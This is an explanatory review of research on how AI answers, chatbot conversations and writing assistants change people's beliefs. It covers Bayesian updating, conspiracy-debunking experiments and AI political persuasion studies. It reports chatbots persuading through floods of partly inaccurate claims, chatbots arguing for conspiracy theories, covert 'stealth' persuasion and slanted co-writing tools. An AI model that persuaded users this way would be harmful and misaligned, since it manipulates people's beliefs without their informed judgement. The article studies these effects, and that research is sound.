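# How AI Recommendations and Generated Text Change What People Believe

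## What belief revision is and how studies measure it

Belief revision, or updating, is a change in what a person believes, or how strongly they believe it, after they receive new information. Some of that information now comes from AI systems, such as generated answers at the top of search pages, chatbot explanations of news stories, and sentences suggested by writing tools. Researchers in psychology, economics and computer science study how this output affects beliefs. In most of their experiments, a person rates a claim, reads what an AI system produced about it, and rates the claim again.

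Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, measured belief revision in a simple way with 304 American adults. In one of their examples, the participant sees a factual claim about the 2016 Summer Olympics and rates it on a slider from 0 (certainly false) to 100 (certainly true). The participant then sees an AI answer saying the location "might be Rio de Janeiro, Brazil", with the Encyclopaedia Britannica as the source, and rates the claim again. If the rating rises from 60 to 85, we can't tell from the two ratings alone whether the AI answer caused the change or, separately, whether the change was reasonable.

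### Credence and Bayes' rule

Philosophers call the number on such a slider a credence: how probable a person takes a claim to be, from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 100. The credence before the message is the prior and the credence after it is the posterior. Bayes' rule gives the standard account of how to get from one to the other, and it is simplest in terms of odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a credence of 0.2 means odds of 0.2/0.8, or 1 to 4. The rule then runs:

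posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a message is if the claim is true than if it is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) explains that for a medical test, this is the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate. For a chatbot that endorses a claim, it is the rate at which the chatbot endorses true claims divided by the rate at which it endorses false ones.

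In an invented example, Anna thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the bridge in her town was built before 1900. She asks a chatbot, and it answers that it was. Suppose the chatbot gives that answer for 90 per cent of bridges built before 1900 and, wrongly, for 30 per cent of newer ones. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.3, or 3, so Anna's odds should rise from 1/4 to 3/4, which is a credence of about 43 per cent. She should be much more confident in the claim than before, but still think it more likely false than true.

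If the chatbot had answered no, the ratio would have been 0.1/0.7, or 1/7, and Anna's credence should have dropped to about 3 per cent. A no from this chatbot is therefore stronger evidence than a yes. If a chatbot answered yes for 90 per cent of bridges of either age, its yes would have a likelihood ratio of 1 and should leave her credence at 20 per cent, however well the chatbot writes. Asking the same chatbot again would not help her much either, because it would probably repeat a mistaken first answer.

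### What makes a revision rational

On the Bayesian account, a revision is rational when the person moves from prior to posterior by conditionalization. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes it, the person reduces to zero their credence in every possibility that the evidence rules out, then scales up the remaining credences in proportion until they sum to 1. Bayesians disagree about which priors are acceptable. Subjective Bayesians accept any prior that obeys the rules of probability. Objective Bayesians also require the prior to be free from bias, which on one version means spreading credence evenly over certain possibilities unless there is a reason not to. Two people with different priors can therefore read the same AI answer, give it the same likelihood ratio and still reach very different conclusions, and on the subjective view neither has necessarily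 made a mistake.

An experimenter cannot fault a person's updated belief (the posterior) without knowing their initial belief (the prior), which is one good reason to ask for a rating before presenting the evidence. If the experimenter also knows how strong the evidence was, Bayes' rule can be used to calculate how far the belief should move. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), participants learning how accurate an AI system was revised their beliefs in the right direction, but only about half as far as Bayes' rule required.

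A rational revision can still lead away from the truth. Suppose Anna's bridge dates from 1920. The chatbot gives the wrong answer for 30 per cent of such bridges, and if Anna gets that answer, she is rational, given what she knows, to revise her belief from 20 to 43.

People can also reach a correct belief for bad reasons. In *On the Relationship between Propositional and Doxastic Justification*, Turri imagines two jurors who follow the same trial and correctly conclude that the defendant is guilty. Miss Knowit bases her conclusion on the evidence, while Miss Not, who has the same evidence, bases hers on the man's suspicious looks. Turri argues that Miss Not therefore does not know that he is guilty. A reader who accepts a correct AI answer because the prose is smooth is in her position. Turri's harder case is a juror who reasons from all the right facts (motive, threats, eyewitnesses, fingerprints)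 but thinks they show guilt only because of a tea-leaf reading. Her belief is also unjustified. By the same argument, a participant's ability to repeat a chatbot's reasons afterwards does not show that she weighed them.

A gain in accuracy alone does not show whether participants evaluated the AI's answer or copied it. In the fact-checking half of the experiment by Wu and colleagues, the AI answer was always correct, and the share of participants' judgements on the correct side of the scale rose from 63.3 to 80.0 per cent. Participants who considered the cited source and those who simply copied the answer would both have contributed to that rise. Researchers can distinguish the two groups only by including trials in which the AI answer is wrong.

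### How far people move

Researchers studied advice before chatbots existed, and they usually measure its influence by "weight on advice". This is how far a person moves from their first estimate toward the advice, as a share of the distance between the two.

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

The weight of advice measures how far a person moves from their first estimate toward an adviser's. If someone guesses that a jar holds 40 coins, hears an adviser say 80 and settles on 50, the weight is (50 − 40)/(80 − 40), or 0.25. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it outright. Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 people. The average weight was 0.32 when the description of the adviser suggested poor advice,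 0.37 when it was neutral and 0.48 when it suggested good advice. The researchers treat 0.5 as the rational weight because the average of two independent estimates is usually more accurate than one alone. That benchmark is fair when neither party knows more than the other, but not when the adviser is plainly better or worse.

The same formula applies to AI advice. Fu and Hanaki (2024), in *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers*, had Japanese students estimate how much of a news article a human had written. The average weight was 0.592 on ChatGPT's estimates and 0.326 on those of fellow students. They had to drop 116 of their 2,610 observations because the formula divides by zero when the advice equals the first estimate. People whose estimates match independent advice have good reason to become more confident in them, but weight on advice cannot measure that change.

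In *Taking Advice from ChatGPT*, Zhang (2023) adapted the measure to probabilities for claims that are simply true or false. The advised answer counts as 1, so a student who goes from 0.40 to 0.70 has moved half the distance to the advice and gets a weight of 0.5. But even an ideal reasoner will often score low. Anna's step from 0.20 to 0.43 was correct, yet it gives a weight of only 0.29, so a low weight does not necessarily mean that someone was stubborn. Zhang also set the weight to zero when students moved away from the advice, which would otherwise have produced a negative weight. This affected 166 of 2,828 answers and raises the average slightly.

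The average weight that participants give to advice doesn't show how each of them responded. If half ignore the advice and half adopt it, the mean weight is 0.5, although nobody compromised. In *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, Helmer, Ventura and colleagues analysed over 100,000 observations from 49 studies with a model that separates declining, adopting and compromising. Compromise was the most common response overall, but in some studies people declined advice more often than they compromised.

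When the AI gives an argument without a number to move towards, researchers measure how much people's ratings change. Ratings drift even when nobody has tried to persuade people, so a good study subtracts the drift in a control group. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had participants in the UK rate their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation, while a control group chatted with ChatGPT about a non-political topic. Ordinary people acting as persuaders moved agreement 4.7 points more than the control chat did, and AI persuaders moved it 8.2 points more than the human persuaders did.

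Reports can describe the same fall in a rating, from 80 to 64, as either 20 per cent or 16 points. Equal shifts in points can also represent very different amounts of evidence. A reader who goes from 50 to 60 per cent confidence multiplies her odds by 1.5, whereas one who goes from 89 to 99 per cent multiplies them by about twelve.

Studies also use different scales. To compare them, researchers divide the shift by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's answers spread, to get a standardised effect. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports one result in three forms. A single conversation with an openly persuasive chatbot about universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, moved attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, or 0.49 points on a five-point scale. When the researchers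 recast one question as a yes-or-no vote, the effect was 21 percentage points. The last figure sounds much larger partly because a neutral answer counted as a no, so a participant who moved from neutral to mildly favourable counted as a new yes vote.

Wu and colleagues measured reversals of a stance separately from changes in its strength. They call a move across the midpoint of the scale a "belief switch", and the number of points moved towards or away from the AI answer's side a "belief shift". A participant can therefore switch by moving only two points, from 49 to 51, or shift 40 points without switching, from 5 to 45. In their data, 21.0 per cent of responses crossed to the AI answer's side, 28.7 per cent grew stronger on a side that the AI answer shared, 9.0 per cent weakened without crossing, and 22.1 per cent did not change.

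The remaining 19.3 per cent moved against the AI answer. Some of those participants had misread which side the answer took, and the share fell to 12.2 per cent when the researchers used the side participants thought it took. Random slider movement may explain some of the rest, but there is no control group from which to estimate how much, because every participant saw an AI answer in every trial.

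### Belief and attitude

A belief represents the world as being a certain way. The textbook chapter *Beliefs and Degrees of Belief* notes that saying someone has a belief does not imply that they have any particular feeling about the matter. An attitude, as the term is used here, is support for or opposition to a policy, person or thing. For example, people can believe or disbelieve that a basic income would reduce employment, a claim that is either true or false, while their support for or opposition to the government providing one is an attitude.

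Experiments often don't distinguish beliefs from attitudes. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), participants reported their "attitude or belief", depending on the topic, before and after a conversation with a language model. Wu and colleagues used the same slider for factual claims and opinions, although 70 means a probability for a claim and a degree of agreement for an opinion. Bayes' rule applies directly only to the probability. A preference has no likelihood ratio, and no fact can show whether a supporter of basic income has moved in the right direction.

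Attitude studies still provide indirect evidence about belief, because people often change what they support after changing what they think would happen. But a conversation can also change an attitude by bringing a different value to mind, without changing any factual belief.

### What the experimental setting adds

A participant who rates a claim, reads an argument and then rates the claim again can guess what result the researchers hope for, and may change the second rating to match. Psychologists call this a demand effect. Sometimes the instructions almost require it. Wu and colleagues asked participants to re-evaluate their beliefs on the basis of the AI output, with the first rating still marked on the slider. A control group does not solve the problem. Velez and colleagues had their control participants chat about their impressions of autumn, so those participants had no argument about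 basic income to go along with. Demand effects are less of a concern when the persuasion is covert, because people who do not know that anyone is trying to persuade them have less to go along with.

Measuring belief again after a delay also helps, because a rating given two months later owes less to politeness and shows whether the change lasted. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), 2,190 believers in conspiracy theories talked with the language model GPT-4 Turbo. Their belief fell by about 20 per cent, and the effect was still there after two months. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* reports that the journal *Science* has since attached an expression of concern to the paper because of inconsistencies in how the researchers screened participants and in the public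 dataset, and that the researchers say a reanalysis upholds the findings.

Many follow-ups are shorter or smaller. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) bases its claim of lasting change on a follow-up with 47 young adults in Hong Kong 14 to 16 days later. In a side experiment by Velez and colleagues, a chatbot's favourable account of social media shifted attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations at first, and the shift was 0.101 three weeks later.

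Paying participants can help or hurt a study, depending on what they are paid to do. Zhang paid students under a scoring rule that rewards honest probabilities, which probably improves the data. Paying people to have the conversation is a problem, because the study then measures what happens once someone is discussing basic income with a persuasive chatbot, and most people may never do so. One remedy is the intent-to-treat effect, the average over everyone assigned to a treatment, including those it never reached. Velez and colleagues had a chatbot slip arguments about basic income into eight weeks of general use. The subject never came up for 40 per cent of the participants assigned to that chatbot, and the intent-to-treat average rightly counts them. But the participants were still paid volunteers with a quota of ten conversations a week.

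### Four routes of influence

The simplest form of influence is a recommendation without reasons. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), the recommendation for an image was either "Over 21" or "Under 21". Fu and Hanaki instructed ChatGPT to return only a number. Recipients can judge such advice only by the reliability of its source, and weight on advice is best suited to this setting.

A ranked feed determines which items people see but makes no claim itself, so readers draw their own conclusions. The likelihood ratio then depends on how the feed selected the items. Ten stories about burglary are weak evidence that burglary is rising if the feed would have shown ten in any year, and a reader who forgets about the selection will change their belief too much.

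People can inspect the content of text they read or co-write, such as the facts in a summary or the source an answer may cite. In co-writing, unlike reading, a person may accept a suggested sentence and send it out as her own. In a conversation, the system's replies depend on what the person has just written, so an objection can get a specific answer. Researchers have found some of the largest belief shifts in conversations.

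The system itself does not hold beliefs on any of these routes, since it can output "Rio de Janeiro" without taking anything to be true. Some philosophers dispute this, but the measures do not depend on it. A medical test has a likelihood ratio even though it holds no beliefs.

Researchers hold three main views about how AI changes beliefs along these routes. Those who hold the evidence view think AI output changes minds chiefly by giving people facts and arguments, which they weigh roughly as they would those from any other source. Others attribute more of the effect to wording, emphasis and selection, which they think shift beliefs without people noticing. Those who hold the small-effects view think AI changes few beliefs in ordinary use, because people left to themselves seldom have the kind of conversation that changes participants' beliefs in experiments.

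## The view that AI changes minds by giving people evidence

People who hold the evidence view think many false beliefs survive because nobody has answered the believer's own reasons. Someone who thinks the US government staged the 2001 attacks on the World Trade Center may base this belief on the temperature at which steel melts. Her friends may disagree, but few of them know anything about steel. A language model can give her a relevant answer in seconds. On this view, that explains most of its persuasive power, and a person with the same facts at hand would be about as persuasive. In Bayesian terms, the believer has never received the messages that are much more probable if her theory is false than if it is true, and when she gets them her credence falls, as it should.

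The reasons people give for their beliefs vary a great deal. In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues collected the reasons of 112 believers in the Great Replacement, the theory that Jews are plotting to replace white Christians with other groups. Of the claims they made in support of the theory, 60 per cent were each made by only one participant, so a leaflet answering the popular claims would leave most of them unanswered.

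Conspiracy theories, which explain events as secret plots by powerful people, are a hard test of the evidence view. Many psychologists think such beliefs meet emotional needs or signal loyalty to a group, in which case counterevidence should do little to change them. Costello and colleagues suggested in 2024 that earlier attempts at correction had failed because the counterevidence was neither compelling enough nor tailored to the believer. A meta-analysis by Stasielowicz is consistent with this. According to PsyPost's *data from 28000 people reveals which conspiracy debunking strategies tend to work*, challenging a theory's dates and numbers worked better than generally encouraging people to be sceptical.

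### The 2024 experiments and their correction

In two experiments Costello and colleagues published in 2024, each participant described a conspiracy theory they found convincing and gave their evidence for it. An AI model summarized this in one statement, which the participant rated from 0 to 100. GPT-4 Turbo then replied to the participant's reasons over three rounds of conversation, and the participant rated the statement again. A control group talked with the AI about something unrelated.

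The researchers also put a version of the chatbot on a public website. Dollman (2025) prints its instructions in *Debunkbot Analysis*. They include how strongly the user holds the belief and direct the model to show, in simple language, that the belief is unsupported. Most of the chatbot's messages were longer than 400 words, while most users wrote fewer than 50.

Belief fell by about 20 per cent on average, but Rabb and colleagues give different effects for the two experiments, 16.8 points in the first and 12.3 in the second. Only the first experiment had a two-month follow-up, and its participants also rated their belief after 10 days. Belief in conspiracy theories that the conversation had not covered also fell. The AI's evidence seems to have been sound. Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION* reports that a professional fact-checker rated 99.2 per cent of the claims true, 0.8 per cent misleading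 and none false.

*Science* issued its expression of concern about the paper in June 2026, while it evaluated the researchers' corrections. Phelan, in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, describes two faults. The paper and the published analysis code applied the participant screening rules differently, and the public dataset contained stray rows from an error in merging code. Both faults affect who counts as a participant and so could have changed the averages, but neither concerns what happened in the conversations.

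The researchers posted corrected files in September 2026, in a new version of *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. The main analyses now include 2,044 people with complete ratings instead of 2,190. The fall in conspiracy beliefs is still about 20 per cent and still lasts two months.

A reanalysis can only show that the same conversations support the same conclusion. New experiments are better evidence. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments at Dartmouth College. Members of the original team ran most of the other replications.

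The public website provides rougher evidence. Dollman found that 61 per cent of its users became less certain of their theory, 23 per cent did not change and 17 per cent became more certain. There was no control group, and the users were mostly educated Democrats who had chosen to visit a site called DebunkBot, so these figures are weak evidence of the size of the effect. Still, a sizeable minority reported a firmer belief after the conversation, whether because of the AI's arguments, irritation or careless use of the slider.

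Across nine trials, AI conversations reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations. Velez and colleagues take this figure from the *AI Trials Observatory* (2026), a regularly updated review by Tappin, Hewitt and Hackenburg. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) gives much larger effects for the 2024 experiments, at 0.79 and 1.15.

Some of that gap may come from the choice of standard deviation. These studies include only people who rate their theory at 50 or above, so ratings are bunched together before the conversation and more spread out afterward. In one group in *Just the Facts*, belief fell by 10.9 points, while the standard deviation rose from 15.6 to 24.6. That fall is 0.70 standard deviations using the first figure and 0.44 using the second. Raw points are easier to interpret for this kind of study.

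### Removing one feature at a time

Something other than evidence could have caused the fall in belief. Participants might have deferred to a machine they thought was neutral, warmed to a patient listener, or given up when faced with very long replies. *Just the Facts* tests these explanations by removing one feature of the procedure at a time. In its first experiment, 1,290 believers each went through one of eight versions with GPT-4.

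| Version | What the researchers changed | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Nothing: a close copy of the 2024 procedure | 10.9 |
| Overt | They told participants that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Adversarial | They presented the conversation as a debate | 11.9 |
| Just the facts | They told the AI to inform and not to persuade | 11.6 |
| Concise | They told the AI to be as brief as it could, which halved its word count | 13.8 |
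| Abstracted summary | They left the participant's own evidence out of the statement to be rated | 13.3 |
| Belief first | They asked for the first rating before participants set out their evidence | 10.3 |
| No facts | They told the AI to persuade without evidence, counterargument or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the last version clearly weakened the effect. Belief fell just as far when participants rated an abstracted summary that left out their specific evidence. This addresses the possibility that participants in the 2024 results lowered their ratings only because they conceded that one piece of evidence in the statement was wrong, while believing in the plot as firmly as ever.

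The experiment was too small to show that the other features made no difference. Each comparison could reliably detect only gaps of at least 6 or 7 points, which is more than half of the baseline effect. Every version except "no facts" had a probability of 97 per cent or more of keeping at least half of that effect, but a friendly tone or an appearance of neutrality could still add a few points.

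Some of the effect remained when the AI used no facts. The abstract of an earlier version of *Just the facts*, with 1,297 participants, called this result null, but the November 2026 version reports a fall of 3.8 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.4 to 6.3. Some of this fall may be drift, because the first experiment had no comparison group that talked about something else. The second experiment had such a group, and its ratings fell by 1.4 points. The AI without facts also still said outright that the theory was false, and contradiction alone may lower some people's belief a little.

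A harder problem is that when the AI could not use evidence, it turned to analogies and feelings instead. In 91 per cent of its opening messages, it asked participants to think about the people the events had affected, such as the first responders of 9/11. In one of the analyses, appeals of that kind were weakly associated with less belief change. So some of the shortfall may come from participants' irritation at being asked to consider the victims, rather than from the missing facts. *Just the Facts* acknowledges that the condition removed several things at once, including specific claims, citations and precision.

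The transcripts also give some support to the evidence view. Costello and colleagues had a language model score the AI's first message in each conversation for 16 persuasive strategies, which they grouped into five families. Belief fell about 4.9 points more for each standard deviation increase in rebutting the participant's claims with evidence, and about 3.2 points more for each standard deviation increase in citing sources and experts. Rapport and storytelling were not clearly associated with the change in belief. The result for sources is ambiguous because a reader may accept a claim on an institute's authority without considering the argument.

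Most participants who lowered their rating said that facts and logic had persuaded them. Turri's example of the tea-leaf juror shows why these reports are weaker evidence than they seem.

The second experiment used a newer model, GPT-5.2, with 903 believers, and tested whether changing their minds required a conversation. A full conversation lowered belief by 14.6 points, and a single message tailored to the participant's reasons lowered it by 11.8. After allowing for the control group, the single message produced an estimated 79 per cent of the conversation's effect, so most of the change comes from one relevant answer, though further exchanges may add something.

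Among participants who started above the midpoint and had the full conversation, 23 per cent ended below it, compared with 1.5 per cent in the control group. Most still thought their theory was at least as likely to be true as false. Average belief fell from 80.5 to 65.9. If those were one person's credences, her odds would have dropped from about 4 to 1 to about 2 to 1, so she would have treated the whole conversation as evidence with a likelihood ratio of about one half. That is a cautious response to a long series of specific rebuttals, though a believer who doubted the chatbot's honesty could defend it.

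*Just the Facts* also allows a test of the claim that nobody has answered these people before. Participants who had already heard many counterarguments changed their beliefs about as much as the rest, though they should have changed less if that claim were the whole explanation. Defenders can fairly reply that the earlier counterarguments were probably general, and that the experiment did not measure whether participants had met the AI's particular points before. But the evidence for the claim is then only the success of the conversations, since what believers had heard was not directly measured.

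### Contradiction without arguments

If participants lower their ratings to please the researchers, telling them they are wrong should work about as well as arguing with them. Rabb and colleagues tested this with 1,224 Americans who endorsed an antisemitic conspiracy theory. One group talked with the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which argued against the theory. A second talked with it about working from home, and a third read a statement that their belief was a dangerous conspiracy theory, with no arguments. The debunking conversation lowered belief by 13.1 points more than the unrelated conversation and by 9.3 points more than the statement.

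Politeness may explain some of the immediate change, since someone who has spent several minutes in a patient exchange may feel more pressure to concede something than someone who has read one rude sentence. Rabb and colleagues therefore go slightly too far when they conclude that politeness cannot explain the result. But about half of the immediate change was still detectable a month later, and politeness towards a chatbot is unlikely to last that long.

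*Dialogues on Democracy* (Hopkins, Costello and colleagues, 2026) complicates the evidence view. It describes two experiments with 1,802 Republicans who believed that fraud had affected the 2020 US election. Some had a conversation with an AI tailored to their information, and others had one tailored to their values. Both reduced confidence in the fraud claims, with no significant difference between them. If facts alone changed minds, the first should have had a larger effect. But the AI checked participants' factual claims in both versions, so the experiments compared two ways of presenting facts and didn't test facts against values.

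### When few facts are available

If a chatbot changes minds by giving people evidence, it should be less persuasive when little evidence is available. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, tested this in the days after two shootings in the United States. They studied 472 participants after the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024 and 1,042 after the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Investigators had found no manifesto from Trump's attacker and almost nothing about his motives.

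The conversations still reduced belief, though by less than those about older theories. Compared with an unrelated chat, they lowered participants' belief in their own theory by 7.0 points after the assassination attempt on Trump and by 7.5 points after Kirk's death. They also lowered it by 5.6 and 6.5 points more than a fixed list of the facts known at the time, which another group read. The list alone therefore lowered belief by only about a point compared with the unrelated chat.

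This result rules out a crude version of the evidence view, on which people change their minds whenever they come across the relevant facts, because the facts had to address what the person had said. The view also needs a broad definition of "evidence". After the assassination attempt on Trump, the AI relied less on factual rebuttal than it did with older theories. It put more emphasis on how little was known yet and asked more open questions. In one message, it distinguished a lack of full transparency from a deliberate cover-up.

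That still counts as giving a reason. A person who treats official silence as proof of a plot has misjudged the likelihood ratio, because officials also say little in the first week when there is no plot. Someone who realizes this should become less confident of a plot, even without learning anything new about the shooter. The Trump results fit that account quite well. Participants became less confident of a conspiracy, but their trust in the official explanation did not detectably rise, and at that point there was hardly an official explanation to trust.

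It is less clear whether people carried the lesson over to later events. Two months afterwards, police found another gunman on Trump's property. Participants who had been through the debunking conversation had about half the odds of saying that only a select few would ever know the truth about that incident. In a similar follow-up after Kirk's death, the researchers found no significant effect on conspiracy beliefs about an attack on a church in Michigan. General belief in conspiracies was 3.3 points lower, which was barely statistically significant.

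### Expert persuaders and the number of claims

If evidence is what persuades people, a well-prepared human expert should be able to match a chatbot. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited such people for their experiments on British policy questions. They hired the best performers from a four-round persuasion tournament with 1,154 online workers. They also recruited 19 professional canvassers, who had each held about 10,000 conversations over their careers, and 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the policy questions, spent about eight paid hours researching them and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

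The tournament winners, canvassers and debaters were all more persuasive than untrained people but less persuasive than the AI. The tournament winners moved agreement 7.2 points more than the control chat did, the canvassers 6.9 and the debaters 8.3. The AI moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The researchers also estimated an effect for each of the 275 human persuaders in the first two studies, and none exceeded the AI's average.

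The researchers then tried to close the gap by giving 43 of the debaters eight hours with a tool that showed them which of their earlier conversations had worked and what the AI would have written in their place. The debaters improved by one point, which was not statistically significant, and the AI still led them by 4.1 points.

Limiting the AI's speed and message length made much more difference. In the first study, the debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took about 95 seconds over each, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its estimated lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, and the number of checkable factual claims in its conversations fell from about 37 to about 12.

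The researchers had told the AI to persuade by supplying information, the approach that worked best in their 2025 comparison of persuasion strategies. Across the 13 groups of human and AI persuaders in the first two studies, the average number of claims per conversation accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in how persuasive the groups were. Participants' ratings also fit the view that the AI persuades by giving evidence. Slowing the AI down lowered their ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned by about 12 points each, compared with about 7 points for their sense that it had understood them.

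However, the number of claims can't fully explain how persuasive a conversation is. Coaching led the debaters to make about 1.6 more claims per conversation, an increase of 54 per cent, which implies a total of fewer than five. Yet they were about as persuasive as an AI that made about twelve. Either their claims were more persuasive on average or something else in their conversations made up the difference. Holding the AI to human speed changed its claims, but it also made participants wait a minute and a half for each short reply.

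### Do people respond to reasons or to quantity?

These results may support the evidence view, since people changed their views more when the AI gave them more reasons. But people may instead have given in because the AI made more claims than anyone could check, 37 in 15 minutes.

Bayes' rule shows why more claims can rightly have more effect. Suppose each claim for a conclusion is weak evidence that multiplies a reader's odds by 1.1. If the claims are independent, twelve of them multiply the odds by about 3 and thirty-seven multiply them by about 34, so a reader who moved no further after thirty-seven claims than after twelve would be ignoring evidence.

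But the researchers had assigned the AI a side, so the claims in these conversations were not an independent sample of the facts. The AI would have produced a long list of points for that side whether or not the policy was a good one, so the length of the list is no evidence either way, as with the burglary stories in the ranked feed. A careful reader would ask how good the best points are, given that the AI was looking for points on one side only. The same method can also lead people towards false beliefs, as Costello, Pelrine and colleagues found when they had chatbots argue for conspiracy theories (*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, 2026).

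The participants in the policy experiments do not seem to have been careful readers in this sense. Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and participants' feeling that the persuader had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion as accurate ones, and participants felt they had learned just as much from them. The total number of claims also predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Hackenburg and colleagues leave three explanations open: each claim may add a little, a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that suits a given person, or people may take the length of the list as a sign of a strong case. Only the third is incompatible with the evidence view.

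Defenders of the evidence view have a good answer to part of this. Failing to spot a false claim is different from ignoring reasons. People accept most of what they know about tax policy or vaccines from others without checking it, and a reader with grounds to trust the speaker can reasonably be moved by a claim that turns out to be false. Such trust served participants well in the 2024 conspiracy experiments, where nearly all the claims were true. But this answer relies on the reader's judgement of the source rather than her judgement of the arguments, so the evidence view then depends on whether people trust AI systems to the right degree.

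*Just the Facts* suggests a more direct reply, that choosing the right counterevidence matters rather than the amount. In the concise version, the AI made about 18 claims per conversation instead of 26, and belief fell at least as far. A single message produced most of the reduction in belief that a whole conversation did. Dollman's argument with the public chatbot about whether the coronavirus leaked from a laboratory is a small illustration. After several long and rather evasive replies, Dollman asked for the one piece of evidence most damaging to the theory and got the most convincing answer of the exchange.

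The concise version is weak evidence for this reply. In the policy experiments, cutting the AI's claims from 37 to 12 reduced persuasion by 4.2 points. Hackenburg and colleagues plot persuasion against the logarithm of the number of claims, and on that curve a cut from 26 claims to 18 would reduce persuasion by only about 1.5 points, far less than *Just the Facts* could detect. Even 18 claims are more than most people can check. The single message and the failure of the fact list after the two shootings are better evidence, because in both cases what mattered was whether the material addressed the person's own reasons.

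Psychologists generally expect changes of mind to fade faster when people have not thought the arguments through, but how long an effect lasts is only a weak test of whether evidence produced it. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had shrunk from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The AI's effect lasted at least as well as the humans' did, which counts against the idea that it had merely overwhelmed people. But a loss of 85 per cent is hard to reconcile with people having learned something lasting. The effects on conspiracy beliefs seem to have lasted better, perhaps because a specific rebuttal of one's own reason is easier to remember than three dozen facts about a policy, although those follow-ups came after only one or two months.

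The results so far support the evidence view more firmly for conspiracy theories than for policy questions. In the conspiracy experiments, taking away evidence and argument removed most of the effect, and relevance mattered more than exposure to facts. In the policy experiments, people clearly responded to what the AI offered as reasons, but there is little sign that they could tell good reasons from bad ones. An experiment could test this by giving every participant the same number of claims and varying only whether the claims are relevant. If a dozen true but irrelevant facts about housing changed people's views on rent control as much as a dozen relevant ones, the evidence view would be wrong about those conversations.

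## The view that AI shifts beliefs without people noticing

Much of what AI systems produce doesn't look like an argument, such as when a writing tool finishes a sentence or a chatbot summarises a 1919 strike. People who hold the covert-influence view think such output still changes beliefs. They think readers can't correct for a slant they haven't noticed, whereas someone who argues with a chatbot about who attacked the World Trade Center knows that it disagrees with her and can decide how much of its case to accept.

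A reader may not notice that a text is slanted, or she may notice the slant but not that her own opinion has changed. She may also know that her opinion has changed but be wrong about why. Most researchers asked participants about only one of these possibilities, and some asked about none.

### Why the first answer might stick

In 2023 the psychologist Celeste Kidd and the AI researcher Abeba Birhane argued in the journal *Science* that false beliefs picked up from AI would be hard to correct. They reasoned that people usually ask a chatbot a question because they are unsure of the answer, and that people are most open to learning something new when they are unsure.

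She then gets an answer from a source she is inclined to consider knowledgeable. From early childhood, people form stronger and longer-lasting beliefs when they learn from someone who seems confident and well informed. People show doubt through pauses, corrections and phrases such as "I think", but a language model can produce a wrong answer as fluently as a right one. People also readily see minds in things that have none, even moving geometric shapes, and exaggerated claims about AI encourage them to overrate it.

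Once a person gets an answer from an AI model, they feel less uncertain and less curious, and they give later evidence less weight than they would have before asking. A correction therefore comes too late to have its full effect. People also believe a false statement more firmly the more often they encounter it, even when it contradicts something they already know. Many people can get the same mistake from the same model and pass it on to one another, and the generated text may end up in the training data of later models.

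The claim about later evidence describes a real error, because under Bayes' rule the order of the evidence makes no difference. Suppose the chatbot wrongly tells Anna that her bridge was built before 1900, and she later finds a map from 1900 without the bridge on it. If the map is ten times as probable for a newer bridge as for an older one, her odds that the bridge predates 1900 go from 1/4 to 3/4 and then to 3/40, a credence of about 7 per cent. She should reach the same figure if she finds the map first, but Kidd and Birhane's argument implies that she will end up with a higher one if she hears from the chatbot first. Giving up the search is easier to defend, because nobody can keep checking the date of every bridge. Stopping is reasonable as long as she is right about how reliable the chatbot's answer was.

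Kidd and Birhane drew on research about children, human speakers and repeated statements, but offered no experiment in which people got answers from a chatbot. One of their premises is also too strong, since AI answers can express doubt, such as the "might be" in the answer about the 2016 Olympics. The conspiracy experiments suggest that people can revise false beliefs they hold quite firmly, although those participants hadn't got their beliefs from an AI system. A direct test would give people a false AI answer and a good correction, and vary which came first.

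### Writing with a slanted assistant

In the first co-writing experiment, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society (*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*). Some used a writing assistant that the researchers had configured to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad. Another 500 people judged the opinions in the posts. The assistant affected what participants wrote and shifted the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

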